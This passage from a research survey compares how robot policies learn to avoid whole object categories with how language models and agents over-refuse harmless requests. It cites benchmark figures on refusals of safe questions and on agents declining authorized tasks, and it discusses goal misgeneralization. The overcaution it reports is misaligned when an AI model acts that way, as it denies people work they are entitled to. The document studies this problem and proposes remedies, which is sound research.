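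The difference may not mean anything. The totals are close to those for Safety-ObjNav, which has 200 test tasks. If these are the same tasks, FLaRe had about four steps of unsafe contact and SafeVLA about 13. The robot getting caught on a pitchfork once could account for the whole difference. The table gives no margin of error, and it doesn't establish whether SafeVLA made the robot more or less likely to avoid dangerous equipment.

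Dangerous equipment made up less than 0.2% of FLaRe's cost, while corners and blind spots made up 96%. If costs during training were in similar proportion, nearly all of the pressure on the shared multiplier would have come from collisions, and the policy would have had few chances to learn anything specific about handsaws or grenades.

### Electrical appliances

The researchers also looked for safety behavior beyond the five predicates. They had GPT-4 examine recordings of unsafe behavior and suggest new conditions to check. One was improper interaction with electrical appliances, such as printers and microwaves. Training had included no predicate for electrical appliances, but SafeVLA's average cost for this condition was 0.015, compared with 0.351 for FLaRe.

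Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the policy learned a general safety logic instead of memorizing five rules. Category avoidance could also explain the results, since a policy that avoids anything resembling dangerous equipment might avoid microwaves too. These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations because both kinds of policy would avoid improper contact.

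A third explanation is simpler than either. The robot may have become better at not bumping into things, including things that plug in. The other new conditions fit this well:

| New condition | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electrical appliances | 0.351 | 0.015 | 96% |
| Repetitive or erratic movement | 5.362 | 0.240 | 96% |
| Getting stuck in or hitting doorways | 1.548 | 0.065 | 96% |
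| Making an object fall | 0.679 | 0.185 | 73% |
| Hitting a wall | 0.210 | 0.025 | 88% |

The cost for appliances fell by the same proportion as the cost for doorways. A robot that has to find objects in other rooms can't avoid doorways as a category, so it must have learned to go through them with less contact. The same skill would keep it from scraping a microwave.

The appliance predicate also added few new violations, since the five original predicates already covered 99.5% of those it flagged. For instance, driving into a printer that had just gone out of view would count as a blind-spot collision whether or not printers were classed as electrical. The policy had therefore already trained on costs for nearly all of these events.

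To tell general safety from general avoidance, someone would have to ask the robot to do safe things with appliances. It could go to a microwave, or pick up an unplugged hair dryer and put it on a shelf. The comparison tasks would use ordinary objects of similar size in similar places. With S as the success rate, the quantity of interest is

$$D = \big(S^{\text{SafeVLA}}_{\text{appliance}} - S^{\text{FLaRe}}_{\text{appliance}}\big) - \big(S^{\text{SafeVLA}}_{\text{other}} - S^{\text{FLaRe}}_{\text{other}}\big)$$

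If safety training lowered success with appliances from 85% to 65% while success with other objects stayed at 85%, D would be −20 points and category avoidance would be the likely explanation. If both fell by 20 points, D would be zero and the robot would have become worse at its tasks overall, or more cautious about everything. FLaRe is a reasonable stand-in for the policy without safety training because it had the same starting point and was trained on the same tasks.

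Such a test would need only about 70 appliance tasks per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 65%. Showing that performance fell less on other objects would take more tasks. The researchers could first sort their existing results by target object, but the 200 navigation tasks cover many kinds of object, so there would be only a few tasks for each.

The closest published comparison groups results by type of room. In tests on unfamiliar scenes, SafeVLA and FLaRe both succeeded 32% of the time in a group that included kitchens and hospitals, with average costs of 0.4 for SafeVLA and 3.5 for FLaRe. A policy that avoided everything hazardous might have done worse in those rooms. However, the tasks there could have been about finding a chair, so the equal success rates don't show how the robot would respond to a request involving a stove.

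### Can avoidance be deep and still too broad?

FLaRe tended to incur higher costs on tasks it failed, while SafeVLA's costs were similar whether it succeeded or failed. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest "a deeper integration of safety principles rather than superficial avoidance." In extreme cases, where finishing the task might be impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20 and FLaRe's was 71.68.

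SafeVLA makes a similar argument from changes in the robot's surroundings. Altering the colors, lighting and materials in the simulated homes lowered success on the navigation task by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The average cost rose from 1.85 to about 2.9, which is above the training budget but far below FLaRe's cost in unaltered homes.

These results make it unlikely that the policy depends on something as fragile as the color of a wall, but they don't rule out category avoidance, which can be just as robust. A robot that recognizes a handsaw under any lighting and always stays away from it would pass both tests. A robot that gives up before it touches anything would also fail at low cost. When the researchers scrambled the word order of the instructions, for example, SafeVLA's cost fell to 1.29 while its success rate dropped to 19.5%.

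The researchers acknowledge that their constraints are binary and apply uniformly, regardless of severity or the instruction. Brushing against a cooler incurs the same cost as brushing against a grenade. They chose this for simplicity and because severity depends on the setting. For example, breaking glassware in a laboratory can be much worse than dropping a cup at home.

In SafeVLA's formulas, the reward depends on what the robot has been asked to do, but the cost depends only on the state of the scene and the robot's action. This matters more for category avoidance, because an instruction to move a gas canister away from a heater adds a reward for touching the canister but doesn't change the cost of touching it. Zhang and colleagues plan to develop constraints that account for instructions and changing conditions, and to test the method on physical robots.

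## How a policy comes to avoid the object when only one use is dangerous

SafeVLA's category-level cost penalizes a robot for touching a handsaw even while putting it away. Even if the designers correct this by penalizing knife handling only when the blade comes near a person, the robot may still learn to avoid every knife, because the cost function affects what it learns only through its training episodes.

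### The missing episodes

Imagine training episodes that involve either a knife or a spoon, with or without a person nearby:

| | Person near | Nobody near |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | Handling it incurs a cost | Handling it is safe |
| Spoon | Handling it is safe | Handling it is safe |

The spoon episodes eliminate some bad rules. A policy that refused to handle anything near people, for instance, would lose the reward for bringing someone a spoon. But "avoid knives" and "avoid knives near people" lead to different behavior only when there is a knife and nobody is near. If training contains no such episodes, the two rules receive exactly the same reward and cost, no matter how long the policy trains on the other three combinations.

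The outcome then depends on which rule the network learns more easily. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to favor rules based on simpler features. "Avoid knives" requires recognizing one object, while "avoid knives near people" also requires recognizing a person and judging a distance, so the broad rule seems likelier. But such predictions are unreliable, because similar experiments can give different results. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than color.

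A physical robot arm has made this kind of mistake. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA called π0 on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they requested one task with the camera in the other task's position, the robot often ignored the instruction and did the task that usually went with that view. It succeeded only 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75% and the robot stopped choosing its task by camera position.

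The third object helped even though the original two tasks still had only one camera position each. Showing a robot scissors both near people and away from them might similarly help it with knives. The analogy is loose, however, because the camera position doesn't affect which action is right, whereas a knife is part of what makes a scene dangerous.

### When the broad rule starts to lose reward

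Take 1,000 training episodes in which a completed safe chore earns 1 and declining earns 0. In 300 of them the robot would have to use a knife close to a person, so it should decline. The other 700 are safe, and the designers gradually replace spoons with knives in these:

| Safe knife episodes | Average reward, "avoid knives near people" | Average reward, "avoid knives" | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
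| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.100 |

The broad rule loses reward from the first safe knife episode, but the loss may be too small to affect what the policy learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a theorem about this. Suppose that total rewards range from 0 to 1 and that training can end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of episodes in which pursuing the wrong goal can cost reward. A policy with the wrong goal can then survive training whenever

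$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

If training gets within 0.02 of the best average reward, the policy can still avoid all knives even when 20 of every 1,000 training episodes involve safe knife use. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and a particular training run might produce the narrower rule sooner.

The broad rule, like AutoRT's ban, can be better for a robot with poor judgment. Suppose a robot that tries to avoid knives only near people misjudges the distance in 1% of the 300 dangerous episodes, and each mistake scores −10. It loses 30 points, so "avoid knives" scores higher if there are fewer than 30 safe knife episodes. If the error rate is 5%, the break-even point is 150 safe episodes.

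### How avoidance sustains itself

Adding safe scenes to the training environment does little good if the robot never touches the knife in them. When it leaves the knife on the counter, it receives no reward and no penalty, and it gets no evidence that handling the knife would have gone unpenalized. Over 1,000 safe requests, a policy that picks up the knife half the time will do so about 500 times, while a policy that picks it up once in 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of never doing so.

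Researchers who study learning from experience call this the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners who repeat what seems good and avoid what seems bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Over many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, even though each learner simply averages the payoffs it received. A learner that gave up after a bad start would never revise its estimate.

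Banks face the same problem, since they learn whether an applicant will repay only if they approve the loan. In *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) note that defaults on wrongly approved loans correct the bank's model, but wrongly rejected applicants produce no data. According to *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020), a model that keeps learning only from approved loans may never correct its wrongful rejections.

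Robot learning methods that train on the policy's own recent behavior, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, are the most prone to this problem. Once the policy stops picking up knives, it gets no new examples of using them safely. Methods that reuse old attempts can keep learning from an early success with a knife, but also from early accidents. Imitation learning can avoid the problem because a human demonstrator picks up the knife whatever the policy would have done. This helps only if the recordings include knives, which AutoRT's rules excluded.

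Demonstrations can also give a reinforcement learner experience it would not gather on its own. Another remedy is forced exploration, in which the training program makes the robot attempt a fixed share of safe knife requests, whatever its policy would choose. If that share is 2%, 1,000 safe requests yield 20 attempts.

Pacchiano and colleagues' method for banks is more selective. Before rejecting an applicant, it adds the applicant to the training data as someone who repaid, retrains the model, and approves the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment. Among applicants the original model would have rejected, the method was three to five times as likely to approve those who would repay as those who would not. It still approves some bad loans. A robot that explored this way would sometimes use a knife dangerously, so the exploration is best done in simulation, or with a blunt knife and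 nobody in the room.

Safe episodes may also help less if they come late in training. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents to reach one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned a weaker preference for the new object's other feature. A robot trained first on dangerous knife scenes and later on safe ones would encounter the knife in both, so some of the early avoidance could remain. Brown and Young's agents learned what to seek rather than what to avoid, so the results suggest, but don't show, that it would help to mix safe and dangerous scenes from the start.

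### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best experimental evidence on gaps in training data comes from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

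When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

The training algorithm's critic also learned the wrong thing. Its estimates of future reward were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A critic that predicts safety costs could have a similar fault, predicting a high cost whenever a knife is visible even though the real cost depends on where the person is.

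A robot that wrongly avoids knives may be harder to correct than these agents, which pursued the wrong goal. An agent running to the end of a level sometimes hits a misplaced coin by accident and gets the reward, but a robot is unlikely to put a knife in a drawer by accident. The 2% figure may therefore be too low for avoidance.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to excessive caution. An agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained only in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps stopped seeking out shields once the monsters were gone, because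 its training had included periods without them.

### Looking for the episodes that matter

The threshold varies between environments and is not always two percent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals called for different behavior. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal unless that share was at least about 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough for agents to learn the right goal.

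The researchers then tried methods for finding informative levels during training. These use regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy gets there. A program called the adversary keeps selecting levels with high regret. If a mouse always heads for the corner of a maze, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese somewhere else, where going to the corner loses more reward. The goal, called minimax regret, is a policy whose highest regret on any available level is as small as possible. In theory, a policy within ε of this goal is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels.

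In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked when informative levels made up 1% of the underlying mix. The most advanced version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it had the unrealistic advantage of being able to calculate the best possible reward for each level.

A more realistic version estimated the best possible reward in a level as the highest reward the agent had achieved there. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one method using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The estimate could be a serious problem for a robot that avoids knives. If the robot has never put a knife away, its best result so far is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero and does not lead the adversary to select more safe knife scenes. A single demonstration of putting the knife away in a scene could correct the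 estimate for that scene by showing that a reward of 1 is possible.

### Editing people out of the picture

SALSA, a training method for robots that move among pedestrians, uses matched scenes to stop a model from relying on a visual shortcut. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with OmniVLA, a vision-language-action model for navigation, and found that it steered farther around things that stood out from the background. It treated a person and an object in the same place much alike, even though its internal activity distinguished people from objects. The model therefore had information that it was not using to choose its path.

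The researchers took 3,809 frames of sidewalk footage and used an image generator to replace pedestrians with objects such as trash cans, traffic cones and potted plants. This produced 26,663 pairs of scenes that differed in whether a person or an object was in the way. Training then penalized the model by

$$\max\big(0,\ 0.15 - (c_{\text{person}} - c_{\text{object}})\big)$$

where each c is the clearance, in meters, that the robot's planned path leaves. The penalty disappears once the person gets at least 15 cm more room than the object. In other pairs, the researchers changed a pedestrian's clothing, pose, age or gender and penalized the model for changing its path.

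A later stage of training dealt with collisions in general. It marked each moment in the footage by how close the robot came to an obstacle over the next second, then taught the model to slow down, steer away or stop. The two stages had very different effects:

| Training | Accuracy in distinguishing people from objects | Near-collisions in 4,902 frames |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 52.8% | 2,460 |
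| Matched scenes only | 96.0% | 2,580 |
| Collision risk only | 36.0% | 1,043 |
| Both | 93.0% | 334 |

Training on collision risk alone made the robot safer but did not teach it to treat people differently from objects, because the training signal depended on distance to any obstacle. When the researchers combined the training stages without protecting what the model had already learned, the later stage left accuracy at 74%. To reach 93%, they had to limit how much important parts of the network could change.

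The improvement in accuracy sounds larger than the change in behavior, since the final model gave people only 4.5 cm more room than objects on average. Most of the testing also used recorded footage rather than a moving robot. In trials with a four-legged robot, however, the safer model did not avoid tight spaces. It reached its goal in all 18 runs through a narrow corridor, while the original model did so in only 2 of 13.

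SALSA is evidence that matched scenes can change which features a policy responds to, but not that they reduce category avoidance. Its paired scenes keep the location the same and change the object, because the aim is to treat people as a special category. Pairs for knives would have to keep the object the same and change how close the blade comes to a person.

### Caution by design

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained an agent to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. They trained it on images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and asking for help always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing, for which no digit was correct.

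An ordinary agent asked for help less than 2% of the time. The cautious version used many neural networks, each trained separately to predict rewards. Their predictions were similar for familiar digits but often differed for clothing, and the agent chose actions that would do well even if the most pessimistic of 20 sampled predictions were right. When it chose its action for each image separately, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 2% of the digits. When it had to choose one policy for all the clothing images together, it asked for help with only 29% of them.

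An agent like this might well avoid knives if it had never handled one safely. That would be a reasonable response to missing evidence, and the avoidance should fade with safe experience, just as the agent rarely needed help with digits. But an agent that has learned "avoid knives" as a shortcut may be just as reluctant without being uncertain, so it would have no reason to ask for help.

### What the training data must contain

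A policy can learn to avoid all knives unless its training data include episodes in which the robot uses a knife safely, in scenes that otherwise match the dangerous ones. The kitchen, camera position, knife and wording of the request should stay the same, while the person's position or the path of the blade changes. The wording should match because a policy could also learn to refuse whenever a request contains a dangerous-sounding word, as some language models do. Safe episodes are just as necessary when the data include refusal trajectories, because if the robot withdraws in every demonstration with a knife, the policy can predict withdrawal from the knife alone.

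Adding variety to the training data can make a policy generalize worse if the variations aren't matched across tasks. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The policy's success on new combinations of task and position fell to zero. Likewise, if all the safe knives are in a workshop and all the dangerous ones are in a kitchen, the robot may learn to avoid knives in kitchens.

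Image editing could supply some of the matching scenes. It would be easier to add a person's hand to the blade's path in a recording of a robot safely putting a knife away than to remove the hand from a dangerous scene. The safe recording already contains the movements the robot needs to learn, and to refuse in the edited scene, the robot only has to hold still or withdraw.

Each hazardous object also needs enough safe episodes of its own. If 10% of training consists of safe uses divided evenly among 20 hazardous objects, each object gets 0.5% of training. A policy could handle 19 of them correctly, refuse to touch scissors, and lose only 0.005 in average reward.

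## Language models that refuse harmless requests with dangerous words

Language models are the best-studied example of safety training that also affects harmless cases. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. A model that has learned to refuse requests about killing may refuse this one too, much as a robot trained on dangerous knife scenes may leave a knife on the counter. Researchers can test a language model on thousands of questions without setting up physical scenes, so they know far more about over-refusal than about category avoidance in robots.

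### "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person"

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Some use a word with a harmless second meaning, such as "kill" in "kill a Python process". Others keep the violent meaning but give it a harmless target, such as weeds, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The researchers also made small edits to produce 200 unsafe questions, for example by changing "a Python process" to "a person". A model that refuses every question containing "kill" correctly refuses the question about killing a person, but it also refuses the harmless one about Python.

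They tested three models, two of them with and without a block of standing safety instructions:

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 with safety instructions | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B without them | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
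| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

A partial refusal might warn the user against killing before suggesting ways to kill time at an airport.

Llama 2's instructions more than doubled its full refusals of safe questions. They barely improved its handling of unsafe questions, because even without them the model fully refused nearly all of these and partly refused the rest. Meta removed the instructions after criticism that included an early version of this study. Similar instructions offered a much better tradeoff for Mistral 7B, which answered most of the unsafe questions without them.

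Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models react too strongly to certain words and miss what the whole question means. They suspect that "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the training data. A robot could learn to avoid knives in the same way if knives appeared mostly in dangerous requests in its training data.

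Llama 2 seems to have understood some of the questions it wrongly refused. With its safety instructions, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in harmless contexts. When a user asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it acknowledged that this might be a video game and refused anyway. It may have been applying too broad a rule, but a refusal rate can't distinguish this from a learned reaction to a word.

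### Current models

Language models now rarely refuse the XSTest questions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8%. The rates were much higher on two newer collections of harmless requests, at 6.2% to 32.8% on the hard portion of OR-Bench and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject.

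None of these figures measures how often models refuse everyday requests. The XSTest questions have been public since 2023, so developers can train on them. The hard portion of OR-Bench contains requests chosen because strong models still had trouble with them.

Another of Jordan's results suggests that current models' refusals often depend on more than the topic. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests. A model that refused because of the topic alone would have refused both versions.

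Biology is an exception for at least one model. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was asked 12 harmless questions about biological research five times each, and it refused 55 of the 60 times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1% of the full set, which also includes riskier questions. Refusing almost everything on a subject is about as close as a language model comes to category avoidance. It could still be deliberate caution, like AutoRT's ban on sharp objects, and the refusal rate isn't enough to determine that either.

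Some refusals now come from separate classifiers that screen requests and can block them regardless of how the model would have answered, so retraining the model would not remove these refusals. Anthropic expects the classifiers around its Fable 5.1 model to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses while it works on their accuracy. Over-refusal rates also vary between models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest of any recent model. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, however, it found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more of the harmless ones.

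### Harmless details in harmful examples

Safety training commonly pairs harmful requests with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model comes to associate refusal with everything in those requests, including the harmless parts. One of their examples is a request to explain the steps for breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. Its harmless parts include the references to a cabinet, documents and an office, and the request for an explanation of steps. The researchers call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

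To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. The filing cabinet request became a question about retrieving the documents legally and securely. They then gave the new request to GPT-4o and started again if it refused.

The training objective balances refusals against ordinary answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{answer})$$

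Here ℓ is the penalty for giving the desired response too low a probability, and α sets how much the refusals count. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 that had lost its original safeguards, then tested it on the extracted triggers and on three increasingly loose rewrites of them:

| Harmless requests | Refused before training | Refused after training, α = 0.2 | Refused after training, α = 1 |
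|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extracted triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100.0% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

With α at 0.2, the model refused less often as the requests moved further from the harmful originals. With α at 1, it was trained only on refusals and refused nearly everything. Similarly, the robot policy that Liu and colleagues trained only to stop could no longer do any of its permitted tasks.

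Xue and colleagues also compared a safety-trained Llama 2 model's internal state for each ordinary test request with its states for the refusal triggers. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were.

This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. The researchers measured the model's state at the last position before the answer, where it may already reflect a coming refusal. The model refused about 95% of the triggers, so a request's state could resemble theirs simply because the model was about to refuse that request too.

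The proposed remedy is to use the triggers as the harmless half of the training data, each paired with a helpful answer. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The results for Llama 3 were:

| Training | Everyday requests refused | Harmless requests that resemble misuse refused | Math problems refused | Harmful requests answered |
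|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 57.2% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and matched examples | 21.1% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The model trained on matched examples did far better than the Alpaca model, with about a ninetieth as much data. The paper's text describes refusals as falling below their level before safety training, but in these results they remain above it. The model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled misuse, and it also answered more of the harmful ones. The Alpaca model was a weak baseline, since it refused 96% of math problems and so answered almost nothing.

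The results depended heavily on how closely the examples matched. When the researchers trained on the rewrites that dropped one detail, the model refused 54.6% of everyday requests, up from 21.1% and almost as many as with Alpaca. It answered 3.5% of harmful requests, down from 8.0%.

### Learning the difference before learning to refuse

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why refusals of dangerous and harmless requests tend to rise together. If a training step makes a model more likely to refuse request x, its effect on another request x′ is roughly

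$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

K is large for two requests when the same weight changes would alter the model's response to both. Lu and colleagues found high values of K between toxic requests and harmless ones that sound toxic, and ordinary safety training hardly changed these values. Each training step that teaches the model to refuse "kill a person" therefore also pushes it toward refusing "kill a Python process".

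Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 500 toxic requests and XSTest's 250 safe questions. It makes the model's internal representations more similar for requests in the same group and less similar for requests in different groups, focusing on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The model then undergoes ordinary safety training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 toxic requests paired with refusals.

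The researchers compared this with safety training alone and with a version that simply added XSTest's safe questions to the ordinary training data. The table uses OR-Bench, because two of the three methods had trained on XSTest:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B: safe responses to toxic requests | Llama 3 8B: harmless requests answered | Llama 3 8B: safe responses to toxic requests |
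|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety training alone | 34% | 95% | 59% | 93% |
| Safe questions added | 53% | 95% | 59% | 91% |
| Contrastive refinement first | 71% | 94% | 85% | 91% |

Contrastive refinement greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, but it weakened some general abilities. For instance, Llama 3's accuracy on a set of elementary science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

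Adding the safe questions as ordinary examples did not improve Llama 3's results on this test, whereas Xue and colleagues got a large improvement from about the same number of examples. This may be because Xue and colleagues derived each safe example from a harmful request in the same training set, while the XSTest questions were not derived from the toxic requests that Lu and colleagues used. The two teams also weighted their data differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

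### How much a single word matters

If lexical overfitting is the cause, changing one word should change how often a model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested this on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and replaced one influential word with a less alarming synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

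A separate model judged that only 61% of the edited requests still asked for the same thing as the originals. Among those, the edits lowered refusals by 2 to 16 points, so wording still mattered, but less than the headline range suggests.

The researchers then ranked a whole vocabulary. They first made two versions of 96 prompts, one with a word such as "bomb" and one with a neutral word such as "garden", and recorded how the model's internal state just before it answered differed between the two. They averaged these differences to get a direction in the model's internal space. Pushing the state along this direction made refusals more common, and pushing it the opposite way made them less common, which shows that the direction affects refusals and isn't just correlated with them.

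The researchers appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B often refused, then ranked the words by how far each moved the model's state along the direction. On new prompts, half of them harmless, words from the bottom 1% of the ranking lowered refusals by 16.5 points and words from the top 1% raised them by 36.7.

Sexual terms and slurs ranked above weapon words such as "bomb" in their influence on refusals. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile on prompts that the model already tended to refuse, but only at the 70th on plainly harmless ones. Style words, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", were at the other end of the ranking. Reassuring words that the researchers chose by hand, such as educational or professional ones, did not lower refusals.

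The models also distinguished safe from unsafe uses of "kill". When the researchers compared pairs of safe and unsafe XSTest questions along the refusal direction, the unsafe question scored higher in 94% to 99.8% of pairs. A model can therefore represent the difference between killing a process and killing a person while the word "kill" still pushes it toward refusal. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between internal representation and behavior in their sidewalk navigation model.

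### Hazards in pictures and in actions

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) gave 18 vision-language models the same harmless request, to describe an image, and varied the image. The hazardous images were pictures of written text, such as a question about making a bomb, and their harmless counterparts might contain a question about making a cake. The hazardous images did not show knives or fires, so the test may be less relevant to robots, which see objects as well as reading instructions.

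GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the hazardous images and 0.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the hazardous images, but it usually described them without any warning. The researchers wanted a safe completion, in which the model describes the image and points out the danger. GPT-5-Nano gave safe completions most often, in 12.9% of cases. The researchers scored safe completions as refusals, so they accounted for about nine-tenths of GPT-5-Nano's 14.5% refusal rate.

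Some models mistook the text in the picture for their instructions. GPT-4.1, for example, sometimes responded to the question in the image instead of describing the image. A knife on a counter contains no text that a robot could mistake for instructions, so these refusal rates are a poor guide to how a robot would react to the knife.

A closer comparison comes from agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, built 1,000 families of four tasks. The tasks in each family use the same tools and a similar workflow, but vary in how dangerous they look and whether the agent has permission:

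| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Ordinary work | Harm disguised as ordinary work |
| Looks risky | Authorized work that resembles misuse | Openly harmful work |

GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the disguised harmful tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 99.9% and 40.4%.

An agent can fail to complete an authorized task without refusing it. The small model SmolLM3-3B completed 4.6% of the authorized tasks that looked risky, but it did badly at nearly everything. Yang and colleagues therefore count a failure as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step when it still had a safe way to finish, and the record of its actions indicates that it misjudged the risk or its permissions.

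They also found that the standard version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, while a version with its safeguards removed completed 90.2%. Most of the standard model's failures were therefore probably due to caution rather than inability. Removing the safeguards also lowered its safety score on disguised harmful tasks from 97.4% to 66.4%.

The researchers then trained a separate model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action. Its training examples included harmful plans to redirect, mistaken refusals to correct and good reasoning to leave alone. The trained model raised GPT-5.5's completion of risky-looking authorized tasks from 28.7% to 57.8% without lowering safety on the disguised harmful ones. However, safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. An untrained version raised completion to 46.7% but cut safety on the disguised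 tasks to 87.6%. GuardAgent, an existing tool that checks actions and blocks unsafe ones, lowered completion to 18.2%.

*SteerBench-Work* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models had to decide whether to let an agent's next action go ahead. They held back 28.1% of the acceptable actions and allowed 1.0% of those they should have stopped. A low refusal rate in conversation evidently doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate when a model has to approve or take an action.

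### From words to objects

Over-refusal and category avoidance could arise in the same way. In both, a cue that predicted harm in training, such as the word "kill" or the sight of a knife, also appears in harmless situations. The argument from K doesn't require text input. If a VLA processes a dangerous knife scene and a safe one similarly, teaching it to withdraw from the first will also make it more likely to withdraw from the second. Researchers could estimate K for pairs of robot scenes before safety training and test whether it predicts which safe tasks the robot later fails.

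The language-model experiments also support the case for closely matched training scenes. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, removing one detail from the safe examples eliminated most of their benefit. A recording of a robot using a knife safely in a different kitchen might therefore help less than the robot's designers expect. This hypothesis still has to be tested on robots, and the refusal rates measured in language models don't apply to robots.

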